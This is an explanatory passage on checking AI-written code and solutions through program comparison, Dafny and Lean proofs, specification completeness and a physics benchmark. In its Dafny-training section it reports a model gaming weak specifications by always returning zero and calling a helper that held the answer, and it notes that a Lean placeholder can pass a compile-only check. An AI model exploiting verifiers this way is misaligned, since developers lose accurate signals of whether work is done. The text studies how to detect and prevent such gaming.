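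A third checker, for structured data, accepted none of 80 wrong responses because it couldn't read any of them. Its false-positive rate of zero therefore doesn't show whether it can tell right responses from wrong ones. Ray recommends reporting how many responses a checker can read alongside its error rates. Even a checker that reads every test response and makes no mistakes may still fail on cases that nobody thought to test.

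### Comparing independent programs

If two programs give different outputs for the same input, and only one output can be right, at least one program is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, use this fact to find errors without a reference solution. Let I be the probability that two programs, drawn independently from the same model, disagree on a random input. Let E be the probability that one such program gives the wrong output. Whenever the two disagree, the first is wrong or the second is, or both are, so

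I ≤ E + E = 2E

The error rate is therefore at least half the rate of disagreement.

Suppose three of ten leap-year programs ignore the century rule and the other seven are correct. The mistake affects 0.75% of years, so E is 0.3 × 0.75%, or about 0.23%. A random pair contains one program of each type 42% of the time, so I is about 0.32%. A thousand comparisons, each with a new year and a new pair, would have about a 96% chance of revealing the disagreement. If all ten programs ignored the rule, comparing them would never reveal the mistake.

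The researchers generated ten programs per task with each of 16 models and compared the programs on 1,000 inputs. Among tasks where a model's programs had errors, the programs disagreed on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. These are shares of tasks, not of wrong programs, and a disagreement doesn't identify which program is wrong.

Agreement between programs was weak evidence of correctness. On MBPP tasks where no programs disagreed, they differed from the reference 19% of the time on average, compared with 30% across all tasks. Some of those differences may come from unclear task descriptions or faulty references. With GPT-4o, two programs per MBPP task exposed 40% of the tasks with errors, ten exposed 72% and fifty exposed 81%. The cost rose from about $9 with ten programs per task to $44 with fifty. Using more inputs made less difference than using more programs.

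The inequality also assumes that every input has a single correct output. If a task allows results in any order, two correct programs can return different outputs, and a developer who discards every task where outputs differ will lose good samples.

### What a formal proof adds

Formal verification replaces sample inputs with a proof. The developer writes a specification in a precise language, and software checks a proof that the code satisfies it on every input the specification covers. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that this includes unusual cases nobody thought to test.

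The specification for a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers, a and b, requires the result to be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. The code returns a if a > b, and otherwise returns b. In the first case, the result equals a and is greater than b. In the second, it equals b and is at least a. These two arguments cover infinitely many pairs of numbers. A proof about a program with a loop also needs an invariant, a statement that stays true after every pass through the loop.

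Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, distinguishes two kinds of tool. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes the proof and the software checks each step. In a verification language such as Dafny, automatic solvers do the routine reasoning, and whoever writes the program supplies hints when the solvers get stuck. Verification languages take less work to use but can express less.

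Unlike a test, which is most informative when it fails, a proof is most informative when it succeeds. A failed proof attempt shows little, because the program may be correct and the proof hard to find. A developer who labels every unproved program "wrong" will therefore create many false negatives.

### A specification for sorting

A completed proof is only as useful as its specification. Suppose a developer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. This function satisfies the specification:

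```python
def sort(numbers):
    return []
```

An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so a verifier can prove that the output is always sorted. Adding requirements one at a time rules out more of these programs:

| Requirement added | Wrong program that still passes | Its output for [3, 1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Always returns an empty list | [] |
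| It has the same length as the input | Returns a list of zeros | [0, 0, 0] |
| Every number in it occurs in the input | Repeats the first number | [3, 3, 3] |
| Every number occurs equally often in both lists | None | |

The last requirement makes the output a rearrangement of the input, so [1, 2, 3] is the only list that qualifies. A test on [3, 1, 2] would have caught all three wrong programs, because it checks the whole answer rather than one property of it. Developers can therefore combine a proof with a few ordinary tests. The final specification still doesn't limit the running time, so a program that tries one order after another until it finds a sorted one would also pass.

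### Measuring whether a specification is complete

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses a second proof to detect specifications that are too weak. The first proof shows that the code's output always satisfies the specification. The second, if it succeeds, shows that any output that satisfies the specification must equal the code's output.

In one of their examples, a function correctly returns the larger of a and b, but the specification requires only that the result be at least a. The function can be proved to meet the specification, but the second proof, that the specification allows only the correct result, fails because the specification also allows 3 when a = 1 and b = 5. The second proof would fail for the same reason if a specification of sorting required only ascending order.

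When the researchers applied this *equivalence score* to existing Dafny collections, the pass rate was 76% for DafnySynthesis, 61% for CloverBench and 43% for DafnyBench. An earlier review had found faults in 10% of a set of expert-written specifications. Among 50 of those expert examples, the score revealed another nine with an ambiguous specification or faulty code.

A correct program can fail the second proof. For example, a search function may be allowed to return any position where a value occurs. If the value occurs twice, the specification correctly permits two answers, so it can't imply the one the code returns. A pass can also be misleading. If the task is to sort a list, a function that always returns an empty list is wrong, but it is exactly equivalent to the equally wrong specification "the output is empty".

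Zeng and colleagues saw this happen when models wrote both the code and the specification. On their new problems, GPT-5 had the highest rate of equivalent pairs, at 2.65% with four attempts per problem. Many of those pairs solved a simpler problem than the one the user described. The researchers therefore have a model translate the specification back into ordinary language so that the user can compare it with the request, although in their experiments a language model made that comparison.

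### Training on Dafny verdicts

A model trained with reinforcement learning can exploit a weak specification just as it can exploit a weak test suite. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs, using the verifier's result as the main reward. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but a closer look at five of those tasks showed that the model had learned shortcuts.

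One task, about packing cowbells, required only that the result be zero or more. The model wrote a program that always returned zero, and Dafny correctly verified it. In another task, about the usable area of a farm, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model's program just called it. That program was accurately labeled as right, but the model had learned nothing about solving the problem. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the increase came from shortcuts.

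Tan then had a language model rate a larger collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks and kept 1,149 whose specifications seemed faithful and not too revealing. The filter also removed the easiest tasks, so some of the rejected specifications may have been sound. In a new experiment on the filtered tasks, a 30-billion-parameter model had up to four attempts and could read the verifier's error messages. Training raised the share of held-out tasks it solved from 5.4% to 31.1%. The reward in this experiment penalised any program that changed the specification or made Dafny assume something false, because a false assumption can make any claim provable.

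### Proofs for 123 software libraries

These projects became much larger in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which looks for bugs by running software on large numbers of generated inputs. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases had to fix bugs before a proof was possible. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs total 180 million lines, an average of almost 1.5 million per library. That is too much for anyone to read, but software checks the steps, so people need to examine only the statements proved and the assumptions behind them.

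The claims are narrow. A typical proof covers a small, single-threaded test program that uses the library and is compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors. It shows that the program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, which is far more than testing could establish. But the proof doesn't cover longer inputs or parts of the library that the test program never uses. It also doesn't show that the library's answers are right. The faulty leap-year function has no memory errors, so it could pass such a proof and still be wrong about 1900.

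A proof also depends on the software beneath the verified code. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. It reports a buffer overflow, a type of memory error, in the Lean runtime, which the program needs to run but the proof did not cover. Claude's proofs concern the compiled instructions that the processor executes, so the compiler can't introduce errors after the proof. They still rely on an accurate description of how the processor behaves.

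### Physics problems as theorems

*Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) brings this approach to physics with Lean4PHYS, which consists of a library, PhysLib, and a benchmark of 200 problems from textbooks and competitions. PhysLib gives every quantity a type, such as length, time or speed, built from the seven SI base units. Lean can then check dimensions automatically on every line, and it rejects a statement that adds a length to a time before any proof begins.

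The researchers turn each question into a theorem, so "find the acceleration" becomes "prove that the acceleration is 6 metres per second squared". A language model writes a step-by-step solution, whose physical laws and starting conditions become the theorem's premises. One expert writes the formal statement, and at least two others check it.

In one problem, an object's position after t seconds is 3t² − 2t metres. The premises include the law for constant acceleration, x = ½at² + v₀t, where a is the acceleration and v₀ the starting velocity. The two expressions must agree at every time, so ½a = 3 and v₀ = −2. The theorem to prove is that a is 6 metres per second squared and v₀ is −2 metres per second. If the reference answer gave a as 5, no proof could exist unless the premises contradicted one another. A proof therefore also checks the reference answer, a check the Infinite Problem Generator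 never made.

The researchers gave each model 16 attempts per problem, with and without PhysLib in the prompt:

| Share of problems proved | Without PhysLib | With PhysLib | Harder competition problems, with PhysLib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 39.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0% | 34.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 11.5% | 14.5% | 5.9% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 9.0% | 12.5% | 8.8% |

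The last two models specialise in mathematical proofs in Lean. Without the library, they did better than the general models, but they gained much less from it, perhaps because they were less able to use unfamiliar definitions. Another version of *Lean4Physics* gives slightly different scores, with Gemini at 40.5%, and reports that Gemini proved 22 theorems in thermodynamics and DeepSeek's prover six. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show what current models can prove.

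A pipeline that uses Lean as its verifier must also confirm that a proof is complete. The benchmark's statements come with a placeholder where the proof should go, and Lean compiles a file containing that placeholder with only a warning. A verifier that checked only whether the file compiled could therefore accept a theorem with no proof. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), which tests provers on the same benchmark, calls for kernel-level auditing of proofs. Lean's kernel is the small core program that checks every step.

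### Valid proofs from the wrong premises

Lean checks whether the answer follows from the premises, but not whether the premises describe the physical situation. If the position problem omitted the ½ and used x = at² + v₀t, Lean would accept a proof that the acceleration is 3 metres per second squared, and the units would still match. Similarly, assuming that energy is conserved through the bullet's impact would allow a valid proof that the block in the ballistic pendulum rises 45 metres.

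A premise can also be a correct law applied to the wrong case. Suppose a theorem about a skydiver who has been falling for a minute assumes a constant acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. Lean can prove from this that the skydiver's speed is 588 metres per second, but air resistance limits a skydiver to roughly 55 metres per second. The proof is valid, and using a better AI model to prove the same theorem would give the same answer.

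Contradictory premises are worse, because every statement follows from a contradiction. The earlier sphere on a 45° slope can't roll without slipping if the coefficient of friction is 0.1. If a theorem assumes that it does, and also includes the law that limits the friction force, Lean can prove that the sphere's acceleration is 4.95 metres per second squared, 6.24, or any other value. A developer can look for this fault by having a prover try to derive a contradiction from the premises alone. Finding one set of values that satisfies all the premises shows that they are consistent.

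Writing the conditions down makes them easier to review. One competition problem in the benchmark has an explicit premise that friction can't exceed the coefficient of friction times the force pressing the surfaces together. The rolling formula leaves out this condition, and an expert reading the theorem can see whether it is there. But the force-balance equations are also premises, so the model that writes the proof never has to decide which forces act on the object. Whoever writes the premises decides this, and Li and colleagues needed at least three experts per problem to write and check the premises.
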